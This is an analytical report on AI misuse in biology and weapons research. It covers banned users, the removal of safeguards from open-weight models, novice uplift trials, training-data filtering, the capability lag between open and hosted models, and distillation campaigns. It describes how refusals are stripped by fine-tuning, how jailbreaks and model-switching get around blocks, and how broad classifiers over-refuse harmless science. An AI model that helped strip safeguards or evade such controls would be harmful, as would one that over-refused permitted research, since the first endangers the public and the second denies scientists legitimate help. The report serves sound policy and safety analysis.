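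In October 2026 OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so it is impossible to tell whether any concerned biology. OpenAI also promised more cautious answers when a user's recent conversations contain warning signs of violence. ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks, even when that information is available elsewhere online.

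### Can outsiders check these accounts?

Readers of Anthropic's report have to trust the company on nearly every important point because they can't look up the grant applications, ask the scientists for their side, or judge whether the help was as limited as Anthropic estimates. Combs, in *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*, quotes a social media user who complained that the company was again making claims that "cannot be verified", and mentions accusations that AI companies spread alarm to show how powerful their models are.

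Anthropic had a commercial reason to care about its image. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* notes that the company was planning to sell shares to the public that autumn. The cases also support policies Anthropic already favours, including limits on access from certain countries.

But the report also discloses that a banned operator returned within days, and that Claude had helped write the code for sending questions to Anthropic's competitors. A company that wanted only to look vigilant would have little reason to admit such embarrassing details, so the admissions make the report's basic facts more believable. They lend less support to Anthropic's interpretations, such as its estimate of how much a model helped.

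Anthropic also has a strong reason for withholding names. If these scientists are innocent, publicly linking them to biological weapons could ruin their careers or endanger them. Some outsiders know more, because Anthropic shared its findings on the first case with governments and other AI companies. Those companies may be able to check part of the account against their own records.

An independent reviewer could examine such cases in confidence without exposing anyone. Anthropic has been criticized for not arranging outside checks on a related question, the biological risk of its models. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees, based on the public evidence, that the model probably falls below the company's higher danger threshold, but calls it "highly concerning" that Anthropic had not asked third parties to verify that conclusion.

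Some critics object mainly to companies making these decisions at all. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that AI companies have to make value judgements for a whole society without democratic oversight. US Representative Greg Casar, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that the country was counting on companies to block weapons of mass destruction voluntarily. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful models for serious national security risks.

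Reviewing a model before release would not settle these disputes, however, because in most of the five cases the hard question was about the user.

### Scientists banned by mistake

Some of the people Anthropic banned may have only been doing harmless research in countries where the company doesn't allow access to its models. Anthropic comes close to saying so, since it describes them as working scientists and doesn't claim to know their intentions. It says it banned the two toxin researchers because of their location, a rule it can enforce without deciding whether someone is dangerous. But the rule also excludes every harmless scientist in those countries, and it wouldn't apply to a dangerous one working somewhere access is permitted.

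Banned users can appeal. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic received about 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans, or roughly one for every 30 appeals. These figures cover bans of every kind and don't include a count of biologists. The low reversal rate could mean that most bans were right, or that the company is reluctant to reverse its decisions.

AI companies sometimes suspend accounts by mistake. In April 2026, a company lost access to more than 60 Claude accounts without explanation and could appeal only through an online form. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude*, Anthropic later restored the accounts, and the suspension was apparently a false alarm. Other users said they had been filling in the same form for months without success. The case did not involve biology, but a laboratory that lost its accounts in the same way would have to appeal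 through the same form.

Many more scientists have their questions blocked than get banned. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company released Claude Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic then consulted internal and outside experts and rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses.

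Anthropic drew complaints for blocking too much. OpenAI's reported instruction not to refuse too often was an attempt to avoid that problem, but OpenAI drew complaints for answering too much. A change that reduces one kind of complaint will usually increase the other.

### No public nuclear case

There seems to be no comparable public case involving nuclear weapons. None of the seven kinds of misuse in Anthropic's report is nuclear, and its six weapons cases, from China, Russia and Yemen, all concern conventional weapons such as rockets and drones. The lack of a public case fits the view that obtaining nuclear material is the main difficulty, but companies and governments could also have reasons to keep a nuclear case secret.

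A nuclear case might also be hard to recognize. In one of the conventional cases, a buyer in Moscow used Claude to find suppliers and write purchasing documents, probably for Russian government and defence customers. Anthropic found such activity especially hard to detect because each request looked ordinary. A secret nuclear programme would also have to buy equipment without revealing its purpose, and a classifier that looks for conversations about nuclear weapons could easily miss such purchases.

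## What changes when a model's weights are public?

Anthropic could find its five cases because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic or its partners control. If the same scientists had downloaded an open-weight model, its developer would have had no accounts to investigate and would not have seen their questions. Publishing the weights removes every safeguard that depends on the developer running the model. The two remaining protections are the model's training to refuse, which other people can undo, and the gaps in what it learned.

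### Which safeguards disappear

Anyone can download a typical open-weight model without proving who they are. People who run it themselves can leave out the classifiers. The developer receives no record of what users ask, so it can't notice a suspicious pattern or report it to the police, and it has no account to ban.

Once a model's weights are public, its developer can still publish a correction, but anyone who prefers the faulty version can keep it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the general point that developers lose control once they publish the weights.

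A model's tendency to refuse is part of its weights, so a downloaded copy keeps it, but in most open models that tendency is weak. Reflection, the company behind the open-weight model Beam, tested 13 open models, including Beam, on 398 high-risk biology requests. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Muse Glimmer declined 77.1% of the requests, Beam 64.6%, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B 61.3%. None of the other ten declined more than 35.9%.

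When a model's weights are public, people can also remove its refusals altogether. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper, a computer scientist who specializes in AI safeguards, counts about 7,000 open models whose safeguards someone has deliberately removed. A novice who wants a weapon may lack the skill to remove safeguards, but that no longer protects the public once someone with the skill publishes an altered model.

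Size is still a practical obstacle. Beam has 501 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary personal computer, so many people will use it through a company that hosts it. That company can add classifiers and monitoring, but these protect only against misuse by its own customers.

### How developers have argued that a release is safe

If a model's refusals can be removed, testing it with them in place is a poor measure of what people will be able to do with it. OpenAI addressed this problem when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI's researchers, acting as attackers might, trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

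Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a hosted model that OpenAI rated below its "High" level of danger. At most, it slightly increased the biological capability available from open-weight models. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the model.

The method is good because it tests the model in the form a determined person might use. But OpenAI could try only the techniques it knew in 2025, and gpt-oss will remain available to people who have better ones.

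Reflection released Beam in November 2026 and relied more on comparison with rival models to assess its risk. It rates a model's risk as "Limited" if the model doesn't materially shift the balance between attackers and defenders, or materially widen the range of threats, relative to comparable open-weight models. Reflection gave Beam this rating for biological weapons.

Part of the evidence was a trial with 20 novices, none of whom had a scientific education or a degree beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-release version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They didn't know which model they had. Each person had five hours to write a plan for producing a dangerous virus, with only the model to help. A specialist graded the plans against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria, which made up 80% of the score. The other 20% depended on how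 far the plan progressed through the stages of the work.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

Reflection took this as slight evidence that Beam is safer than Kimi K3, and concluded that neither model gives novices material help. It also noted that the result was not statistically significant, that the task covered a single virus, and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The trial was also small enough for one person to shift a group's average. The participant who scored 56 earned about 85% of the Kimi group's points, while the other nine averaged about 1.

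The trial is almost no evidence that Beam is safer. Only three people scored above zero. Three can't split evenly between two groups, so even if the models were identical, Beam's group would have had fewer of the three half the time.

It is also weak evidence that Beam is no more dangerous than Kimi K3, and that comparison matters more for the decision to release Beam. Suppose 10% of novices could score above zero with Kimi K3 and 40% could with Beam. A trial with ten people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about 15% of the time.

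The trial also couldn't measure uplift, because it had no group working with only the internet. The many zeros suggest that the task was too hard for most novices in five hours, which fits the Active Site result, but they don't show what somebody could do in two months.

Reflection's account of the trial doesn't mention removing Beam's refusals. If the refusals were active, they may explain part of Beam's low score, and they wouldn't hinder someone using a copy altered to remove them. OpenAI's older study was better suited to assessing an open release in this respect. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

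### How small steps add up

Beam's exam results show why comparison with rivals is so persuasive. Reflection gave the 13 open models 100 questions about laboratory work with human pathogens. Beam came first with 61%, but GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 60.7%, and three other models scored 60%. Before Beam came out, someone who wanted this knowledge could already have downloaded a model with nearly as much of it.

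This reasoning is sound for a single release. Blocking Beam would have deprived its legitimate users of a model without taking much away from anyone dangerous. But each of the 13 models can be defended this way, by pointing to the others, and the public can now download all of them. Every one scored at least 48.3% on the exam, where 31% is enough to beat the median expert, though answering exam questions is still far from building a weapon.

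Small increases in danger can add up when each new model is compared with the most dangerous one already available. Suppose developers may release any model that raises some measure of danger by no more than 5% over that baseline. If 15 models in a row reach this limit, the danger roughly doubles (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08), and after 48 it is about ten times as high, even though every developer has followed the rule. In practice the increase would be slower, because many new models are weaker than the best existing one and add nothing.

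Imprecise tests make the problem worse. A developer whose trial would usually miss a fourfold difference can honestly report finding no material change. The new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next comparison, along with any increase the trial missed.

Comparing models' capabilities can also miss the effect of cost. Reflection advertises that Beam needs a quarter to a third as much computing as many models of its class. A model that is no more capable than its rivals can still add to the risk if many more people can afford to run it.

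One remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do on a particular date or with the internet alone. Another is to set a ceiling that no open model may exceed, whatever competing models can do. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o3 worked somewhat like a ceiling, because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level without reference to open models.

Reflection's framework is more flexible, even for the worst outcomes. For hacking, it applies the rating "Critical" only when a model contributes decisively to an attack that would not have been possible with an already released open model or a leading model that lacks strong safeguards. Under that definition, one developer's careless release can loosen the standard for all the others.

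### Does it help to withhold one model?

Developers can reply that a ceiling is pointless if their competitors ignore it. Hall, in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, presents the growing popularity of Chinese open-weight models as a sign that safeguards controlled by individual developers can achieve little. Researchers cited in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say China's embrace of such models is narrowing its gap in AI with the United States. If an American company kept its model private, the Chinese models would still be available online.

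The reply is right about a model with several equals, as Beam's exam scores suggest, but it is much weaker for a model that is clearly ahead. Withholding that model's weights keeps the public from downloading its abilities until another developer catches up. Governments could use that time to strengthen defences outside the model.

Each developer can truthfully say that withholding its own model's weights would change little because comparable models are available, but developers together decide whether those models are available at all. Companies often face this kind of problem with pollution or overfishing, where a shared rule can achieve what one firm's restraint can't.

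*Beyond the Binary* proposes a tiered rule for releasing models. How openly a developer could release a model would depend on how well it had assessed the risks and demonstrated the model's safety, rather than on ideology or commercial pressure. The paper also finds that safety practices differ greatly between companies and between countries, which makes it difficult to get developers to agree.

A developer can still make a public release safer through its choice of training text, because altered copies of the model can contain only what the original learned or what somebody later adds. This holds even when the developer can't control anything after the release.

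### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can remove material on dangerous subjects from their training text before they train a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model trained this way stays ignorant of those subjects when somebody else controls it. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group.

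The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the full text and some on filtered versions. A simple program first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist vocabulary. Fewer than 10% of documents were flagged. In the strictest version, the team discarded all the flagged documents. In a milder version, a second program read some of them and put the harmless ones back. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

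The researchers then asked the models multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer got 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. To correct for this, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which a model could not compare the options. In that format, the filtered models did about as well as chance. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

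Next, the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on scientific text about it. Existing safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models substantially resisted it for up to 10,000 steps. They also still lacked the knowledge after the team retrained them for harmless purposes, although this retraining quickly eroded the other safeguards. That durability is useful in an open release, because a business that customizes a model may unintentionally weaken its refusals.

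The longest attempts took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so the experiment shows resistance to a fairly modest effort. A state or a rich company could train for much longer. It would still need suitable text to train on, so filtering would work better if access to the most sensitive biological datasets were also restricted, as some have proposed.

Filtering does little to stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered well. Another kind of safeguard made the models less able to use such passages, but none of the defences withstood further training combined with access to the right passages.

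O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can look up dangerous text doesn't need a model to read it. That is a fair reply for an expert, but it's less convincing for a novice, who may need the model to explain the text. A filtered model might explain it badly because it lacks the background, but multiple-choice questions can't measure how much help it would give.

The researchers also tried teaching models false information about the dangerous subjects. This worked no better than filtering alone, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology exam afterwards. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess well.

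Another reason for caution is that Beam has about 73 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and a more capable model may be able to infer some of what a filter removed. Filtering also withholds the same knowledge from a vaccine researcher as from an attacker, and the developer can't restore it for the researcher alone once the weights are public.

Developers have been slow to show how filtering training text affects large models. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering harmful text in 2025, but none explained precisely what they had removed or how well it had worked. More than a year later, Reflection filtered duplicates, sexual material, personal data and practical hacking material out of Beam's training text. It lists filtering for specific kinds of harm as future work. Beam ranked first on the pathogen exam, which suggests that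 a lot of sensitive biology remained in the text.

### The case for open weights

Many legitimate users want a model that no company can monitor or switch off. With an open model, a laboratory can keep unpublished results on its own machines, and a business doesn't have to worry that a supplier will close its account by mistake. Scientists in countries where Anthropic blocks Claude can use one without breaking anyone's rules.

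*Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that researchers and businesses like open models because the models can be retrained and combined, and usually cost less. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, a British policy organization, thinks the clearest argument for open models is political. If a few companies control the most capable AI, they gain a great deal of power over everyone who depends on it. Open models make the technology more like a public good.

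Open models provide this benefit even if they are somewhat behind closed ones. A customer with a decent alternative can refuse a company's terms, and a government can check a supplier's claims about AI against a model it can inspect. The benefit doesn't require every model to be open, so the most dangerous ones could stay closed.

Research is another strong argument for making weights public. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how removing part of the training text changes a model. Outsiders can't do this work through a company's website, where they see only the model's answers. Researchers also learned much of what they know about the weakness of open-model safeguards by examining the weights.

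Supporters of open weights also argue that openness makes models safer, because more people can look for faults. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes this defence but concludes that open weights favour attackers, since the models have less protection and nobody can recall them. The argument is usually based on a comparison with open-source software, where a volunteer who finds a flaw can publish a repair, and users install it to protect themselves. But an attacker whose copy of a model gives dangerous biological help has no reason to install a repair. Finding the fault still helps the developer improve the next model.

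Public weights help defenders more against hacking than against biological weapons. Defenders can use the same open model as hackers to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. A hospital can't protect its patients from a new disease this way, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to produce than a software repair.

Both sides of the debate over open models have strong commercial interests. *Media Monitor* describes a public dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants the United States to develop more open models, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who favours more caution. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either open or closed models, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with open ones. In September 2026 Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3, an open model from its competitor Z.ai, posed a major risk of cyberattacks.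 The warning may be correct, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in making it.

*Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the debate about open weights distracts from a larger danger, which is that the leading companies' unreleased models are far ahead and could soon start improving themselves. It concludes that governments should stop that work and need not ban open models. The writer discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models. Even if the argument is right about self-improving AI, it has little bearing on weapons, because a terrorist can download an open model but has no access to one that stays inside a company.

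### Which models would a first attack involve?

In October 2026, Casper and three colleagues tried to work out how a major AI-enabled attack might happen. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, covers cyber, biological and chemical attacks and ends with nine falsifiable predictions. According to the center's *Technical AI Governance Research* page, the predictions draw on safety research and on three years of criminal misuse of leading models.

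In an interview for *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), Casper expects that a major attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a leading closed model with poor safeguards. The study discussed in the interview counts an attack as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws.

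There is some evidence that people turn to other models when one refuses their requests. The platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 later sent its biology questions to more permissive models. In April 2026, researchers from a Department of Homeland Security centre showed US lawmakers models stripped of their safeguards and reported that extremists increasingly use such models, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

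On the other hand, the most capable models are still closed, and an attacker who needs the best help may prefer to steal or rent access to one. The biological cases that companies have made public all involved hosted models. This is weak evidence against the prediction about open models, because developers can look for misuse only on models they host.

The prediction's claim about closed models is hard to test. If a closed model helps someone carry out an attack, almost everyone will conclude afterwards that its safeguards were poor. A fair test would require deciding beforehand which closed models count as well protected, and AI companies have no agreed way to measure that.

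## How fast do dangerous capabilities spread?

Open-weight models have tended to match the best hosted models after three to ten months. That range comes from tests of general ability and of hacking. There seems to be no published figure for biology, so any estimate of when a dangerous biological capability will spread is partly a guess.

### How researchers measure the lag

Researchers measure the lag between hosted and open-weight models by choosing a test score and counting the months from when a hosted model first reached it to when an open-weight model did. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same scores, on 20 January 2025, so the lag for those scores was 4.3 months.

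This method measures the age of the hosted models that today's open models can equal, so it can't give a lag for a capability that no open model has matched yet. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single index of general ability. In October 2025 it found that open models trailed the most capable models by three months on average, and in May 2026 it found that the average gap since January was four months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open model, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as a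 hosted model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate figure for hacking. A forum analysis of 17 tests compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers aren't supposed to see.

| Who measured it | What they measured | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
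| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| Forum analysis, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The change from three months to four is too small to show that open models are falling further behind. Epoch AI also recalculated its index between the two estimates, which moved Claude Opus 4 from 138 points to 143 while GPT-5 stayed at about 150. Individual scores are uncertain too. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, with a range from 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out in the same week as Kimi K2.6, so this score alone is consistent with a lag of eight months or no lag.

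### Why the estimates differ

The questions in public tests are online, so developers can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. This probably explains much of the difference between the lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's, but CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

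But the private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting services to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured service can make a model perform worse. Makers of hosted models may also have seen parts of some supposedly private tests.

The gap between models varies widely by skill, which averages obscure. On a public exam of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Mythos Preview 92.9%. On a test of building working attacks on software, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview 57.2%. Part of the contrast arises because the exam is now too easy to separate leading models. On an Epoch AI test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs, open models trailed by about seven months. This test is closer than a written exam to what a novice in a laboratory needs from a model, but it is still far from it.

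The measured lag also depends on the starting date. Most estimates count from a model's release, but the company has the model earlier. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025, so counting from the announcement would add almost four months to any lag measured against it. The estimates also leave out models that companies never release. The published figures therefore understate how far open models are behind the best existing models, but they are more accurate about how far open models are behind what the public can use.

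It isn't clear whether the lag is growing or shrinking. The forum analysis found that it was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since. AISI found that the lag for hacking, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, has shrunk.

### What the hacking figures can say about biology

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* warns that hosted models are only around four months ahead of open ones, so safeguards on hosted models offer little practical security if capable, permissive open models are freely available. But the four-month estimate is for capabilities in general.

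The closest thing to a measurement of the lag between hosted and open models in biology is a comparison from August 2025, reported in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*. The open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading hosted model on a test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting in biology. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. This suggests that the lag was short on written biology questions, though a difference in points can't be converted into months.

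The hacking figures show that open-weight developers can catch up within a year on a difficult skill that companies with hosted models try to guard. They can't be used to estimate how many months catching up would take in biology, and AISI rules out applying its results to other capabilities.

Dangerous capabilities in biology may spread at a different rate from those in hacking. A computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a program worked, so a developer can train a model on millions of attempts. Biological experiments take days or weeks and cost money, which should slow every developer's progress in practical troubleshooting. Written knowledge of biology could spread faster than hacking skill, since all developers can train on much the same scientific literature. Four to ten months is a reasonable planning assumption for biology, but it is not a measurement.

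### A capability that appears in January

If a hosted model first shows a dangerous capability in mid-January, a four-month lag means an open-weight model will have it in mid-May. A lag of seven months, the top of AISI's range for hacking, moves that to mid-August, and a lag of ten months, the top of the private-test range, moves it to mid-November.

The capability then has to reach ordinary computers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year. In this example, someone could run a model with the capability at home by the following January. Anyone willing to rent more powerful chips could run one sooner.

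Defenders could use the months before May or November to test how much the capability helps, brief officials and warn the suppliers of sensitive materials. They could not repeat the Active Site trial, which took more than a year. They also would not have time to develop and approve a new vaccine by the usual route, or to build a new system for detecting secret nuclear plants.

The months before open-weight models catch up help defenders only if someone warns them at the start. If the company discovers the dangerous capability in its model late, or keeps the discovery to itself, open-weight developers will be catching up while nobody prepares. Testing before release can give defenders more time to prepare, because the warning then comes before the release date, from which the lag is usually measured.

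The window is more useful in computer security because software is quicker to repair, but people disagree about whether attackers or defenders move faster there. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing company Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos thinks this is overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week as a criminal group can.

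### Distillation

A developer can try to catch up faster through distillation. It sends many questions to a stronger model, called the teacher, and saves the answers and, where possible, the reasoning behind them. It then trains its own model, the student, to produce similar answers. Learning from finished solutions takes less time and computing power than discovering them by trial and error.

Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic calls the method legitimate but objects to competitors using it covertly. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

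In its September report on misuse, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories. Three were the companies it had named in February, and the other four were Alibaba, Z.ai, Xiaomi and SenseTime. Anthropic gave counts for five of the seven.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
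| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The totals can't be used to rank the companies because they cover periods of very different lengths. DeepSeek's total, for example, is less than a tenth of Alibaba's, but its daily rate was about half of Alibaba's average. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax set up a resale service through a shell company, apparently to collect such records.

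Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some customers' requests to Claude and presenting its answers as their own. In one ten-day period, it counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot. If the accusation is true, a test of Moonshot's online service might partly measure Claude and make the lag look shorter than it is. In its test of GLM-5.2, CAISI avoided this problem by downloading the weights and running the model on its own servers.

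The accused companies have said little. *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026) reports that Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg and that DeepSeek did not answer a request sent outside office hours. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to two US senators, and Alibaba did not immediately respond, according to a news report carried by Euronext.

On 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies also accused six Chinese companies of distillation on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the charge groundless, as quoted in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. The ministry said that developers everywhere use distillation, including American companies that have trained on Chinese models, and accused Washington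 of a double standard.

Some independent experts were also unconvinced when US officials claimed in July that Moonshot had distilled an American model to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical innovations. Anthropic's September report is much more specific, but it relies on account records that outsiders can't inspect, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

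### How much time distillation saves

Nobody, including Anthropic, has published an estimate of how many months distillation takes off the lag. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures also don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector. Measuring the effect on the lag well would require training the same model twice, with and without the teacher model's answers, and comparing the results.

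Anthropic reports from its own research that distillation can bring large gains in reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns have therefore probably shortened the lag somewhat. But they can't have erased it, since the forum analysis finds that open models have fallen further behind since early 2025. The lag might have grown more without distillation.

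The effect of distillation on dangerous skills is harder to judge. Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil hacking ability from Claude Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to models that it thought had weaker safeguards. That suggests safeguards can slow the copying of a skill as well as its direct misuse. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* links Kimi K3's weak results in hacking to distillation. This evidence is thin, because CAISI based its preliminary estimate for Kimi K3 on a single test with 41 tasks.

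Biology classifiers may offer less protection against distillation. Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological capabilities even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little biology. A plausible explanation is that the distilled model has already learned the facts from scientific papers and learns from the original model how to reason about them. A classifier could then block every dangerous question and still leave the distilled model better at biology. Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for others to judge how large this effect is.

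Keeping a model away from the public seems to protect it better against distillation. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which are not available to the general public, though it may have missed some.

### How widely people use open-weight models

Nobody can count everyone who uses open-weight models, because people can run downloaded copies privately.

Models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 are appealing partly because they can cost much less to run. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on hacking tasks that both could solve every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks for which GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Lower prices let an attacker try many more times on the same budget.

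The available usage figures suggest, with some caveats, that Chinese models are popular. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. By early September, Chinese models had led American ones on the service for 19 weeks in a row. But use of the top model had risen by 379% in one week, so a launch or a free trial can easily change the ranking. The data also leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, and some of the Chinese models they include aren't open.

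Wide adoption of a model can make it harder for governments to restrict it later, because each company that builds a product on it has a reason to object. Nearly 200 American startups have already urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. Adoption is weak evidence of how many people want to misuse a model, since nearly all of these users are running ordinary businesses.

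### Ability spreads faster than the power to use it

People can download an open model, with all its capabilities, within hours. Laboratory skill spreads more slowly because each person has to learn it, and plutonium has to be obtained separately. So when an open model matches a hosted one, its users can't necessarily make a weapon.

Test scores are a poor guide to that later date. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds that even biology tests designed around practical laboratory skills almost always miss many complications of real work.

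The Active Site trial gives some idea of how much help novices can get from models they can download. Kimi K2.5, an open model from January 2026, scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, hosted models of the generation used in the trial. If general ability is a fair guide to ability in biology, novices have since been able to get about as much help from an open model as the trial's participants had, and few of those participants finished the core tasks. The trial can't show how novices would do with later, stronger open models.

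Trained scientists with a working laboratory, however, can use a new open model on the day it comes out if advice is all they are missing.

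## Who should get access to the restricted capabilities?

Until an open-weight model catches up, the company that hosts the strongest model decides who can use its biology capabilities. During 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered trusted access to people or institutions they had vetted. This is probably the best option for dual-use biology, because a company can learn little about people from their technical questions. But it favours large institutions and does little to stop a member of an approved laboratory who wants to do harm.

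### Answering, refusing and choosing users

The simplest policy is to answer everyone. Scientists lose nothing and the company doesn't have to vet users, but attackers get the same help and the public bears the risk. Anthropic comes close to this with its weaker models, which are trained to refuse some requests but run without biology classifiers. The policy fails if a model is more useful to an attacker than the company's tests suggested.

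A company could instead refuse every question about biology. That would stop dangerous requests that look innocent, which a narrower rule would miss. It would also deny help to students, patients, doctors and scientists, nearly all of them harmless. Users could still get around the rule with a jailbreak. They could also go to another company, as the platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 did.

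Grading answers by sensitivity is less drastic. A model might explain how vaccines work but decline to help with detailed laboratory work on a dangerous virus. Most people would never notice such a rule, but it burdens virologists, toxicologists and others who routinely work in the sensitive areas. It also fails when a harmful project raises the same questions as a harmless one.

Under trusted access, the company checks who those professionals are and what they want to do, then loosens the rules for them. Applicants have to fill in forms and give up some privacy, and people without a recognized employer may not be approved. The checks can fail if somebody lies, steals an approved account or turns against their employer.

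Finally, a company can limit a model to its own staff. This keeps customers from misusing the model, but also from benefiting from it, and an employee or a thief could still misuse it.

Companies combine these policies. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic answered most questions on its weaker models, graded them on its best public model, and restricted a third group to organizations it had vetted.

### The limits on Claude Fable 5

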